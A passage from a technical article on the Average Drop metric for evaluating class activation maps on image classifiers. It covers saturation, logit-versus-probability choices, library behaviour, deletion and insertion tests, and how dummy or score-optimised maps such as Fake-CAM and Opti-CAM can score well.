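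This makes Average Drop hard to compare across networks. Suppose a two-class network has a logit difference of 4 on the whole image and 3 on the masked image. Its confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.953, a drop of 3.0%. People sometimes divide all of a network's logits by a constant to reduce overconfidence. If they divide by two here, the network still uses the same features and predicts the same class for every image. The Grad-CAM maps also stay the same, because halving every weight makes no difference after rescaling. But the confidence now falls from 0.881 to 0.818, a drop of 7.2%.

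Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022), in *RSI-Grad-CAM*, measured how the metric varies with the original score, using 12,525 ImageNet images that VGG-19 had classified correctly. Each image had a single hand-drawn box around the object, covering less than half of the image. They sorted the images by predicted probability and calculated Average Drop and Average Increase for every run of 1,000 consecutive images, which gives a curve for each method instead of a single number.

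Their discussion of the curves covers how the methods rank. Grad-CAM did best at the last convolutional block, and their own method seems to have done slightly better one block earlier. They do not discuss how steeply the drop changes with confidence. Sorting the images by confidence needs no extra runs of the network, and it would show whether a method's good average comes mainly from images the network already scored highly.

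Lucas and colleagues also found that saturation can spoil the map itself. Some implementations of Grad-CAM compute gradients from the softmax output rather than the logit. In a two-class network, this gradient contains the factor Y(1 − Y), which is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.50 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. The map's raw values therefore become tiny at high confidence. Rescaling normally corrects this by stretching the brightest point to 1, but programmers often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When the range of the raw values is smaller than that constant, the brightest weight in the finished map stays below 0.5.

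With Grad-CAM, what Lucas and colleagues call dark heatmaps appeared when the network's output was close to 1. The network classified one photograph of guitar picks with a probability of 100%, and the Grad-CAM map was too faint to see. Multiplying an image by such a map makes it very dark, which could be enough to cause a large drop. When the network is confident, saturation can therefore make the drop misleadingly large by darkening the map, or misleadingly small through its effect on the formula. Computing the gradients from the logits, as Selvaraju and colleagues did in the original Grad-CAM, prevents the dark maps but doesn't change the formula.

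### Logits and probabilities can disagree

Calculating the drop from logits would avoid the saturation that comes from softmax, but a class's logit can fall while its softmax confidence rises. Suppose the logits for "dog", "cat" and "rabbit" are 5, 4 and 0 on the whole image, and 3, 0 and 0 on the masked image. The logit for "dog" falls from 5 to 3, a drop of 40%. But the confidence in "dog" rises from 0.73 to 0.91, so the drop in confidence is clipped to zero.

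Both results are correct. The mask removed some evidence for "dog" but much more for "cat", so the logit for "dog" fell while its confidence rose. A drop in confidence can likewise come from the mask's effect on a competing class, since a rise in the logit for "cat" alone lowers the confidence in "dog".

A more basic objection to using logits in this formula is that, like temperatures in degrees Celsius, they have no natural zero. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the softmax confidences unchanged, so a network that outputs 10, 9 and 5 makes the same prediction as one that outputs 5, 4 and 0. But adding 5 to both the original and the masked logits for "dog" changes a fall from 5 to 3 into a fall from 10 to 8, which reduces the drop from 40% to 20%.

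The formula fails when logits are negative. If the logit falls from −2 to −4, the loss is 2, and dividing it by −2 gives a drop of −100%, so an image that lost evidence improves the average more than a perfect map would. A logit that falls from 0.1 to −3 gives a drop of 3,100%, and an original logit of zero leaves the drop undefined. Even the class that the network predicts can have a negative logit. For example, with logits of −1, −3 and −4, the network has 84% confidence in the first class.

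Softmax confidences avoid these problems because they are never negative and have a meaningful zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call Y the "output score (confidence)", and their example scores of 0.8 and 0.4 are consistent with probabilities. *FeatUp* (2024) explicitly defines the scores as softmax outputs, and *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) uses the score after softmax in a related test that removes the highlighted part of the image. Couairon and colleagues write only "output score", which could mean the score before or after softmax.

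Networks that detect several objects at once often use a sigmoid instead of softmax. A sigmoid turns each logit into a confidence between 0 and 1, independently of the other classes. In the example where the logit for "dog" falls from 5 to 3, the sigmoid confidence falls from 0.993 to 0.953, a drop of 4.1%. The same network and mask thus produce a drop of 40%, 0% or 4.1%, depending on which output the evaluator puts into the formula.

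### What the software computes

The choice between logits and probabilities is easy to overlook when a library calculates the metric. Xplique's *Average Drop* follows the original formula by replacing rises with zero and dividing by the original score. Its documentation recommends applying softmax or a sigmoid if the network returns logits, but the default setting applies neither. If the user doesn't change it, the metric is calculated from the logits. The documentation also gives the range as 0 to about 1, which is true only for scores that can't be negative.

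Xplique describes the division as making the metric "scale-invariant", which is right in the sense that multiplying both scores by the same number leaves the drop unchanged. If the scores are logits, halving them all has no effect on the drop, but adding a constant to them does. If the scores are softmax confidences, adding a constant to the logits has no effect, but halving the logits raised the drop from 3.0% to 7.2% in the earlier example.

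The library returns a fraction, so 0.29 means 29%. Lucas and colleagues also left out the factor of 100 in their calculations. The mask keeps the features that the explanation identifies, as the library's description states. An earlier sentence in the description is confusing because it says a good explanation should identify features that cause a significant drop when masked.

A quick way to check any implementation is to give it made-up scores. For a fall from 0.8 to 0.4, the original formula returns 0.5, or 50%. A result of 0.4 means that the code doesn't divide by Y, and a result of 1 means that it divides by the masked score. For a rise from 0.60 to 0.75, the result should be 0, and −0.25 means that the code doesn't clip. Printing the original scores for a few real images also helps, because any value below 0 or above 1 shows that the network is returning logits.

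## What a low value says about an explanation, and what it does not

Researchers read a lower Average Drop as the sign of a better explanation map. The argument for this has three steps.

1. A good map marks the parts of the image that the network used.
2. If the network sees only those parts, it should keep most of its confidence.
3. Therefore, a map that keeps more of the confidence is a better map.

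Step 1 is a definition of a faithful map, while step 2 is a prediction about how networks behave and has exceptions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues expected confidence to fall somewhat for both methods they compared, possibly because masking removes context. A masked image also differs from the training images, which can lower confidence by itself.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Even if every good map keeps the model's confidence high, other maps can do so for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as leaving most of the image visible.

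A low drop can still be evidence that a map is good, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often bad maps also have a low drop. Suppose half of the maps in a collection are good, and 80% of the good ones have a drop below 10%. If 20% of the bad maps also have a drop below 10%, then 80% of the maps with such a low drop are good. If 70% of the bad maps do, only 53% of the maps with such a low drop are good, compared with 50% of all maps in the collection.

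A large drop is also only evidence that a map is bad, not proof, because step 2 does not always hold. Chattopadhyay and colleagues are fairly careful here, and write that a smaller loss of confidence "suggests" that a map includes more of what is relevant.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Average Drop tests whether the highlighted part of an image is sufficient, meaning that the network keeps its confidence when given only that part. It does not test whether that part is necessary, which would require removing it and checking whether the network loses its confidence.

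A part of an image can be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient for it. Suppose a network recognises "tennis" only when the image contains both a racket and a ball. Its confidence collapses without the racket, but the racket alone is not enough. A map that marked only the racket would therefore have a high Average Drop, even though the racket is necessary for the prediction.

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) defines the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents one. The two regions can differ greatly. In a photograph of several seals, the sufficient region is very small and shows one seal, including part of a face with whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, yet the classifier is over 90% confident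 in "seal". The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover the evidence from all the seals. The paper recommends looking for a region that does well on both definitions.

### A picture with two dogs

A calculation shows what Average Drop does not measure in such a picture. Suppose a two-class network is given a picture of two dogs on a lawn. Its logit for "dog" minus its logit for the other class is −3 when no dog is visible, and each visible dog adds 6. The difference is then 3 with one dog visible and 9 with both, which gives confidences in "dog" of 0.953 and 0.9999.

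| What the map marks | Confidence with only that part | Drop | Confidence without that part | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left dog | 0.953 | 4.7% | 0.953 | 4.7% |
| Right dog | 0.953 | 4.7% | 0.953 | 4.7% |
| Both dogs | 0.9999 | 0% | 0.047 | 95.3% |
| Lawn | 0.047 | 95.3% | 0.9999 | 0% |

The maps of the left dog and the right dog share no pixels but have the same low Average Drop. Each looks like a good explanation, although removing either dog changes little. Both dogs contributed equally to the logit, so a map of only one leaves out half of what the network used.

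Average Drop ranks the map of both dogs first, but by less than five percentage points, and a small disturbance from masking could reverse that order. Finding the second dog therefore improves a method's score only slightly, even though Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who proposed the metric, designed Grad-CAM++ partly to show every dog in pictures where Grad-CAM misses some.

The removal test has the opposite weakness. Its scores for the map of both dogs and the map of one dog differ by about 90 points, but its scores for the map of one dog and the map of the lawn barely differ. A researcher who used only this test might conclude that the left dog was irrelevant.

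*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the same problem in a method that searches for a small map that keeps the classification. If the picture shows several dogs, a map that includes only one of them may be enough, so the search may leave out the rest. The paper therefore adds a term to the search that accounts for how the network classifies what the map leaves out. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) notes that a region in this sense can consist of separate pieces, so two dogs can form one region.

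### Average Drop in Deletion

Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, proposed a removal test to accompany Average Drop. They call it Average Drop in Deletion:

Average Drop in Deletion = (100 / N) · Σ (Y(i) − D(i)) / Y(i)

D(i) is the network's softmax confidence in the class after the evaluator has muted the highlighted part of image i. A higher Average Drop is better, because removing what the network used should lower its confidence.

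The formula divides the drop by the original score but doesn't clip negative drops to zero. If muting the highlighted part raises the confidence, the image counts as a negative drop and lowers the average. This penalty is sensible, but without clipping, a single image with a very low original score can again dominate the average.

Jung and Oh also introduced LIFT-CAM, a method that weights each feature map by an estimate of how much its presence contributes to the logit. They compared it with five other methods on VGG-16, in ten runs of 1,000 random ImageNet images each. The table gives their averages over the ten runs.

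| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Drop in Deletion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 32.07% | 30.77% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.99% | 27.21% |
| XGrad-CAM | 30.52% | 30.46% |
| Score-CAM | 28.33% | 24.81% |
| Ablation-CAM | 28.17% | 32.00% |
| LIFT-CAM | 27.94% | 32.40% |

Grad-CAM++ does better than Grad-CAM on Average Drop but worse on the removal test. Both results held in all ten runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of images. Score-CAM is third on Average Drop and last on removal. The Average Drop column alone does not show that these maps leave out much of the evidence the network can still use when the highlighted regions are removed.

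The reversal is common, but it does not always occur. With another network, ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ again had the better Average Drop and the worse removal score on two of three datasets. On the third, ImageNet, it was slightly worse on both measures.

LIFT-CAM did best on both tests with VGG-16, and Ablation-CAM came second. Both methods choose their weights by estimating what happens when feature maps are absent, which may help them on a test that removes parts of the image.

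With LIFT-CAM's maps, the network's confidence fell by an average of about 28% when it was given only the highlighted part of the image, and about 32% when that part was muted. Either version therefore preserved roughly 70% of the confidence on average. Some of this may come from pixels with intermediate weights, which can remain partly visible in both versions. But it is also consistent with the two-dog example, in which the evidence in one part of the image can substitute for the evidence in another.

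### Insertion and deletion curves

Average Drop and Average Drop in Deletion each compare the whole image with one altered version. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests that change the image gradually.

In the deletion test, the evaluator removes pixels in order of their weight in the map, starting with the highest. After each step, the network classifies what is left. The score is the area under the curve of the network's confidence plotted against the share of pixels removed. A smaller area is better, because confidence should fall quickly once the important pixels are gone.

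For example, suppose confidence starts at 0.9. As the evaluator removes 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels, confidence falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 with one map, and to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with another. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas under the curves of about 0.23 and 0.51, so the first map scores better because confidence falls faster.

The insertion test does the reverse, starting from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restoring the pixels in order of importance. A larger area under the confidence curve is better, because with a good map the confidence should recover early.

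Both tests use only the map's ranking of the pixels, so halving every weight doesn't change either score, but it would darken the masked image that Average Drop relies on. Grad-CAM++ may have scored well on Average Drop because its maps were brighter, and these tests avoid that problem.

Insertion is closer to a test of sufficiency and deletion is closer to a test of necessity, so they can rank maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a trade-off between them. Spread-out maps did better on insertion because they include useful secondary details, while sharper maps did better on deletion. This would explain why RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the tests, leads on insertion, and why the 2022 paper's own method leads on deletion.

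*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion to insertion because the early steps of deletion stay close to the original image, while insertion starts far from it. This choice favours the paper's own method, but the argument is reasonable, and it would also count against Average Drop, which can darken most of an image at once.

### Why higher is sometimes better

| Measure | What happens to the highlighted part | What the number measures | Better |
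|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop | kept | confidence lost | lower |
| Insertion | restored step by step | confidence regained | higher |
| Average Drop in Deletion | removed | confidence lost | higher |
| Deletion | removed step by step | confidence remaining | lower |

Whether a low value is good or bad depends on whether the test keeps or removes the highlighted part, and on whether the number measures confidence lost or confidence left. Readers can't tell this from a metric's name, since a low value is good for Average Drop but bad for Average Drop in Deletion.

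The documentation for the Xplique library is inconsistent about whether a high or low value is better. Its opening says a large drop indicates a good explanation, which fits a removal test such as Average Drop in Deletion, but its note on scoring correctly says that lower values are better.

The word "mask" probably causes the confusion about whether the metric keeps or removes the highlighted features. To mask a feature usually means to hide it, but the mask in Average Drop hides everything except the highlighted features. An evaluator can check what any software does by submitting a map in which every weight is 1. The software should report no drop if it keeps the highlighted part, and a large drop if it removes it.

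### When context belongs in the explanation

A map with a low Average Drop may highlight things other than the object, which is not necessarily a fault. Chattopadhyay and colleagues explicitly allow either the object or its context to be relevant. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the road was part of the reason the model answered "car", a faithful map should include it, although a test that compares the map with a box around the car would count this as an error.

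A low Average Drop also does not mean that the network's reasons are good. For the X-ray classifier that looks for a cross, a map that highlights the cross should have a low drop, even though a cross is a bad reason to diagnose a tumour.

### Fragments that mean nothing to people

The parts of an image that keep a network confident may not be recognisable as objects or context. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for very small sets of pixels that were enough to keep a network confident. They used three kinds of convolutional network and CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. Their procedure repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss reduces confidence least, so the most useful pixels remain until the end.

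Carter and colleagues kept the last 5% of the pixels, about 51 in a 32 × 32 image. One network, ResNet20, classified these fragments with 92.48% accuracy, compared with 92.52% for the full images. Average confidence rose by 0.012 to 0.035, depending on the network. With a random 5% of the pixels, accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing.

Four participants who classified fragments of 100 images were right 19.2% of the time on average, compared with roughly 94% for people looking at full CIFAR-10 images. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network assigns a class with high confidence based on patterns that look like nonsense to people.

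They found something similar with ImageNet photographs, which are larger. Inception v3 needed on average only 9.14% of an image to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were often near the borders. In a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate's outline and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light, they included some of the sky.

A map that marked exactly these fragments would probably have a very low Average Drop, but it is harder to say whether it would be a good explanation. If the network relied only on the fragments, a faithful map ought to show them, however strange they look, as Carter and colleagues point out. But even if a fragment is enough, the network may not have relied on it when the whole image was available. Their two search procedures found different sufficient fragments in CIFAR-10 images, and both sets were valid. The example of the two dogs raised the same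 problem, but with far fewer possible answers.

The fragments were also specific to each network. A ResNet18 network correctly classified 94.8% of its own fragments, but a second ResNet18 trained from a different random start correctly classified only 25.8% of them.

New networks trained only on such fragments did almost as well on test fragments as ordinary networks do on full images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns in the data. One reason for caution is that an existing network's confidence guided the choice of pixels, so the arrangement of the surviving pixels may reveal something about that network's answer.

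Ordinary class activation maps are too blurred to pick out 51 scattered pixels, so these experiments don't show that the maps' low drops come from meaningless pixel patterns. The risk is greater for methods that can set each pixel's weight separately, especially if they search for weights that keep the confidence high.

### Telling similar classes apart

Average Drop uses the confidence in only one class, but people often want to know why a network chose that class over a similar one. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. Grad-CAM's maps for the two classes are nearly identical and concentrate on the body, which doesn't help to tell the birds apart. Zhang, Gu and colleagues criticise most faithfulness metrics because they are based only on the target class and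 leave out its relationship with similar ones. They don't name Average Drop, but the criticism applies to it.

It applies only in part, because softmax makes the confidence in one class depend on the others. If a map reveals only the blue body, the network may divide its confidence between the two birds, and Average Drop will rise. But a map of the whole bird can have a very low drop without showing that the wings determined the classification.

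Zhang, Gu and colleagues propose a measure that they call the relative confidence drop. The evaluator masks a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the most important, and calculates

Relative drop = (P(c) − P′(c)) − (P(d) − P′(d))

Here c is the target class, d is the class most similar to c, and P and P′ are the confidences before and after masking. A higher value is better. "Relative" means compared with class d, and the formula doesn't divide by the original score.

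Suppose the network's confidence is initially 0.80 for Blue Grosbeak and 0.15 for Grandala. Masking the wings changes these values to 0.45 and 0.50, a relative drop of 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70. Masking the body changes them to 0.45 and 0.05, a relative drop of 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. Confidence in the grosbeak falls by the same amount in both cases, but only the wings separated it from the Grandala.

Finer-CAM, the method introduced with this measure, draws its maps from the difference between the logits of similar classes. On a dataset of 525 bird species, it raised Grad-CAM's relative drop from 0.174 to 0.192 when the evaluators masked 5% of the pixels. The area under the deletion curve hardly changed, from 0.079 to 0.076. The gain comes partly from the method's design, which uses the same kind of difference that the measure counts. Zhang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that using the second most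 likely class for comparison optimizes the measure directly. That version scored highest, at 0.198.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, make a similar criticism of insertion and deletion. They argue that "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" are different questions that need different maps. Fur texture may help to tell two breeds apart but be irrelevant to telling a dog from a cat. One of their proposed metrics removes the highlighted pixels in steps of 10% and tracks the difference in confidence between two classes. A single number such as Average Drop can't show which of these questions a map is good for answering.

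### Whether better scores help people

A map with good scores might still be of little use to the person looking at it. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested this with graduates in information and communication technology. (The paper gives the number of participants as 166 in its abstract and results, and as 168 in its description of the sample.)

Each participant saw maps from one of three methods: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, or LIME, which hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three images of one class with their maps. They estimated how often the classifier was right on that class and predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly.

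Grad-CAM helped most. Its users' estimates were off by about 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. But even Grad-CAM's users got 37% of their predictions about individual images wrong, when guessing would get about 50% wrong. Ratings of trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the methods.

Kares and colleagues also calculated seven metrics, not including Average Drop: three of faithfulness (insertion, deletion and monotonicity), two of how concise a map is, one of how much it changes when the image changes slightly, and one of how well it locates the object. Grad-CAM came first on insertion. Guided Backpropagation came first on four of the seven metrics, including deletion, but it was not the method that helped people most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, its maps barely changed when the network had random weights,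 which is a serious failing for an explanation.

Within each group, Kares and colleagues then tested whether better map scores were associated with more accurate estimates. Of 21 combinations of method and metric, 12 showed a significant association. Better scores were associated with more accurate estimates in five of these and with less accurate estimates in the other seven. Better deletion scores were associated with more accurate estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME. Better insertion scores were associated with less accurate estimates for LIME and had no significant association for the other two methods. The analysis used only 12 classes, so a few unusual classes could have produced some of the associations.

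Another weakness of the comparison between methods is that Grad-CAM's maps were laid over the original photograph, while Guided Backpropagation's were not. This may have made Grad-CAM's maps easier to use, although the original photograph also appeared above every map.

Kares and colleagues didn't test Average Drop, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. Insertion is the closest of their metrics, since it also measures how much confidence the highlighted part can support, and it predicted people's understanding poorly. Insertion may still measure faithfulness well, because a map can correctly show what a network used and still leave a person unable to predict when the network will be wrong.

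## Why maps that reveal most of the image score well

A map that gives every pixel a weight of 1 has a perfect Average Drop. Multiplying each pixel by 1 leaves the image unchanged, so O = Y. The drop is then max(0, Y − Y) / Y = 0, and no map can score lower because negative drops are clipped to 0. This holds for every network, image and class, including classes that do not appear in the image.

The all-ones map explains nothing, because it is the same whatever the network does. Less extreme maps also benefit from revealing more of the image. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that adding irrelevant regions to a map is unlikely to lower the network's confidence, since the masked image then contains more of the original. Confidence can still fall if an added region contains a rival object, such as a cat beside the dog. Even then, the broad map often scores no worse than a precise one. If a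 precise map of the dog raises the confidence from 0.60 to 0.90 by hiding the cat, the metric clips that rise to a drop of 0, which is also the all-ones map's score.

### Fake-CAM

Fake-CAM, the dummy method that Poppi, Cornia and colleagues introduced in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, comes very close to the all-ones map. It has the outward form of a class activation map. It gives each of the N feature maps a grid of weights, all equal to 1/N except for a zero in the top-left corner, so the N grids add up to 1 everywhere but in that corner. (The usual formula would also multiply each grid by its feature map, and the total would then not be 1. Since the paper describes the result as a map of ones, Fake-CAM presumably skips that multiplication.)

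Without the single dark pixel, the map's largest and smallest weights would be equal, and rescaling it to the range from 0 to 1 would mean dividing by zero. The pixel also causes Fake-CAM's high Average Increase, because an all-ones map never changes the score and would have an Average Increase of 0%.

Poppi and colleagues ran Fake-CAM and the real methods on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using six networks. ResNet and ResNeXt in the table are families of convolutional networks, and the number in each name is the number of layers. Among the real methods, Score-CAM had the lowest Average Drop on every network.

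| Network | Fake-CAM | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15% | 26.13% | 66.42% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.24% | 12.81% | 42.90% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38% | 8.61% | 32.99% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.36% | 7.20% | 29.38% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.34% | 7.20% | 28.06% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.26% | 5.37% | 24.12% |

The paper's claim about Average Drop is correct. The paper also says that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on Average Increase with all six networks, but its own results contradict this for two of them. Score-CAM scored higher than Fake-CAM on ResNet-101 (47.93% against 43.98%) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70% against 42.43%).

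Fake-CAM does badly on the deletion test, which removes pixels in order of importance. A flat map doesn't rank the pixels, so they are removed in an arbitrary order and confidence falls slowly. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM's area under the deletion curve was 32.87%, while the real methods had between 8.82% and 11.59%. It was also the worst on the other five networks. The insertion test was less reliable, since Fake-CAM scored better on VGG-16 (35.70%) than Grad-CAM (19.56%).

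Anyone who looked at Fake-CAM's maps would reject them as explanations. Fake-CAM still matters because real methods differ in how much of the image they leave visible, and a method that leaves more visible may gain some of the same advantage without anyone noticing.

### Average Drop beside complexity

Poppi and colleagues measure how much a map reveals by its complexity, which is the average weight of the map. Their formula gives the plain sum of the weights, but they report complexity as a percentage that reaches 100 for Fake-CAM, so they must divide by the number of pixels. The name is a little misleading, because an intricate map can have a low complexity. A map with a weight of 0.2 everywhere and a map with a weight of 1 on a fifth of the pixels and 0 elsewhere both have a complexity of 20%.

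The next table shows both numbers for the real methods. XGrad-CAM is a version of Grad-CAM that rescales the gradients, and Smooth Grad-CAM++ smooths the gradients of Grad-CAM++. XGrad-CAM is equivalent to Grad-CAM on ResNets, so it has no separate result there.

| Method | VGG-16: drop | VGG-16: complexity | ResNet-50: drop | ResNet-50: complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrad-CAM | 73.84% | 13.68% | – | – |
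| Grad-CAM | 66.42% | 15.65% | 32.99% | 22.24% |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 36.72% | 28.09% | 15.21% | 42.25% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88% | 26.33% | 12.82% | 43.99% |
| Score-CAM | 26.13% | 20.27% | 8.61% | 42.05% |

The methods with the darkest maps have the largest drops. On all six networks, Grad-CAM had a lower complexity and a larger drop than Grad-CAM++, Smooth Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. On the five ResNet and ResNeXt networks, the Grad-CAM++ maps revealed 1.8 to 2 times as much of the image as the Grad-CAM maps. It is therefore hard to take the lower drop of Grad-CAM++ as a sign that its maps are better placed. The same doubt already applied to the original experiments, where its maps were also brighter.

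Average Drop also depends on which parts of the image a map reveals. Score-CAM had a lower drop than Grad-CAM++ on all six networks, and a lower complexity on five of them. On VGG-16, it revealed about six percentage points less of the image but preserved about seven points more of the confidence. Its maps must therefore highlight regions that are more useful to the network. Some of this advantage may arise because Score-CAM sets its weights using the class scores of masked images, which are close to what Average Drop measures.

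### Brightening a map without changing its order

One way to isolate the effect of brightness is to raise every weight in a map to the power 1/8. Weights of 0 and 1 stay the same, and those in between increase.

| Original weight | Weight to the power 1/8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0 |

The new map ranks the pixels in the same order of importance as the old one, but a pixel with an original weight of 0.25 now keeps 84% of its value in the masked image. If a map consisted of these six weights in equal numbers, its complexity would rise from 31% to 68%. Average Drop will usually improve, because no pixel is darker than before and many are much brighter.

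Domeniconi and colleagues applied this change to a Grad-CAM++ map to test two other metrics, ROAD and ARCC. ROAD, which uses only the order of the pixels, stayed at 0.71.

It is debatable whether Average Drop should change when a map's weights are raised to a power. If the weights are meant as amounts, 0.84 on a minor pixel means something different from 0.25, and a metric that ignored the difference would be incomplete. But reducing the contrast makes a map less informative to look at, and Average Drop tends to give the resulting map a better score. A researcher could also try several exponents after seeing the scores and publish the best one. As the exponent approaches zero, every weight above zero approaches 1, so a map with no zeros approaches the all-ones map.

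### Highlighting a region that cannot matter

An ordinary photograph contains many pixels that have little influence on the network, and a map can include them with almost no effect on its Average Drop. Showing that the effect can be exactly zero requires a network that provably ignores part of its input, such as the one Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*.

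They started from VGG-16 and removed its last pooling step, so the final feature maps had 14 × 14 cells. The next layer normally has a weight for every cell, but they fixed the weights for the bottom nine rows at zero, so information from those rows could not reach the output. They then trained the rest of the network on ImageNet. Each cell depended on a patch of the image that overlapped with its neighbours' patches, so the remaining five rows still received information from well below their own position. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, had no influence on the output. The network still classified images reasonably well, with 66.5% accuracy on the validation set, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the weights fixed at zero.

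Suppose a map for this network marks the right region in the upper part of the picture, and someone then changes all the map's weights in the blind band from 0 to 1. The masked image now shows the bottom of the photograph, but nothing in that band can affect the network's output, so O and the drop stay the same. The altered map gets exactly the same score as the correct one, even though it wrongly marks an extra quarter of the image as important.

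(There is one exception. If the brightest point of the raw map lies in the blind band, rescaling makes everything else dimmer, and that can change the score. The penalty then comes from the dimmer upper part of the map and has nothing to do with the false claim about the bottom.)

Grad-CAM makes this mistake because it computes one weight for each feature map and applies it everywhere. For example, a filter might respond with a value of 4 both to an ear at the top of the picture and to another ear in the blind band. If the gradient is 1 at the top and 0 in the blind band, Grad-CAM averages these to a weight of 0.5 and gives both ears a value of 2. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies the gradient and the feature map position by position, gives the top ear 4 and the other ear 0.

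Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a version of this for a much simpler network with random weights and more than 20 filters. In that network, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the half that the network cannot use. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, so they tested the trained one on two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same species at the bottom. They made the pictures in one set by joining pieces of two ImageNet photographs, and used a generative model for the other. For the first set, the table gives the map's size inside the blind band as a percentage of its overall size, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This differs from the band's share of the total weight, and an all-ones map would score 49.

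| Method | Size in the blind band (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 |

The second set gave similar figures. HiResCAM got a perfect score, but its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, even though the network could use more than half of that area.

Opti-CAM's result is the most relevant to Average Drop. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tuned it to reach a low Average Drop on this network, and it still put more weight in the blind band than any other method except Eigen-CAM, which builds its maps from the main pattern in the feature maps and ignores the class. This shows that a method can be tuned for a low drop and still highlight a region the network never used, although a test with 200 pictures and one network doesn't show that the tuning caused the problem.

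### When a method optimises the score directly

For each image, Opti-CAM searches for the weights, one per feature map, that give the masked image the highest possible logit for the class. It adds up the weighted maps, rescales the result, multiplies the image by it and runs the network, then adjusts the weights to raise the logit. A map that gives the masked image a high logit will usually give it a high confidence too.

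Opti-CAM succeeds at what it optimises. Zhang and colleagues report that its Average Drop on VGG-16 was 1.3%, compared with 13.5% for Score-CAM and 0.5% for Fake-CAM. On two vision transformers, ViT-B and DeiT-B, Opti-CAM's drops were 0.6% and 0.9%, and Fake-CAM's were 0.3% and 0.6%.

Such a score is weak evidence of quality, because searching improves scores even if the maps get no better. Suppose ten maps for an image are equally good, and their drops vary at random, following a normal distribution with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a method keeps the map with the lowest drop, the expected drop of that map is about 12%. Opti-CAM's search is far more thorough than picking one map out of ten.

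Opti-CAM can't produce an all-ones map, because it combines feature maps and rescales the result so that its lowest value is 0. But its objective has no term that penalises the area a map reveals. Zhang and colleagues note that methods that optimise a mask directly on the image need such constraints. The method of this kind that they tested, Extremal Perturbations, had an Average Drop of 43.0% on VGG-16.

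A metric that the method didn't optimise is a better check. On ResNet-50, Opti-CAM had the worst insertion score (62.0%) and the worst deletion score (19.7%) of the real methods in the comparison, while Grad-CAM had 66.3% and 14.7%. On VGG-16, Opti-CAM's insertion score was again poor, but its deletion score was the second best. Zhang and colleagues object that insertion and deletion favour small, compact maps. That is a fair objection, but if it is right, it also suggests that Opti-CAM's maps are neither small nor compact.

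In another experiment with VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues replaced the explanation map with the hand-drawn box around the object. Average Drop was 67.2% when they kept only the inside of the box and 44.0% when they kept only the outside, so the network's confidence fell less when the box was hidden than when everything else was. They take this as a sign that networks use context. Area probably contributes too. A flat map had 28.5% of its weight inside the boxes, which means the boxes covered that share of the image on average, and the outside revealed about two and a half times as much.

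### Fixed area budgets

The simplest remedy is to reveal the same number of pixels with every map. *Integrated Grad-CAM* keeps the top 15% of pixels, about 7,500 in a 224 × 224 image. Wang and colleagues used a looser limit for Score-CAM, setting half of the image's pixels to zero.

Both limits change the comparison between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. The table lists four results for VGG-16, two with the full map and two with a budget.

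| Test | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, full map (Poppi and colleagues) | 66.42% | 32.88% |
| ImageNet, half of the pixels (Wang and colleagues) | 47.8% | 45.5% |
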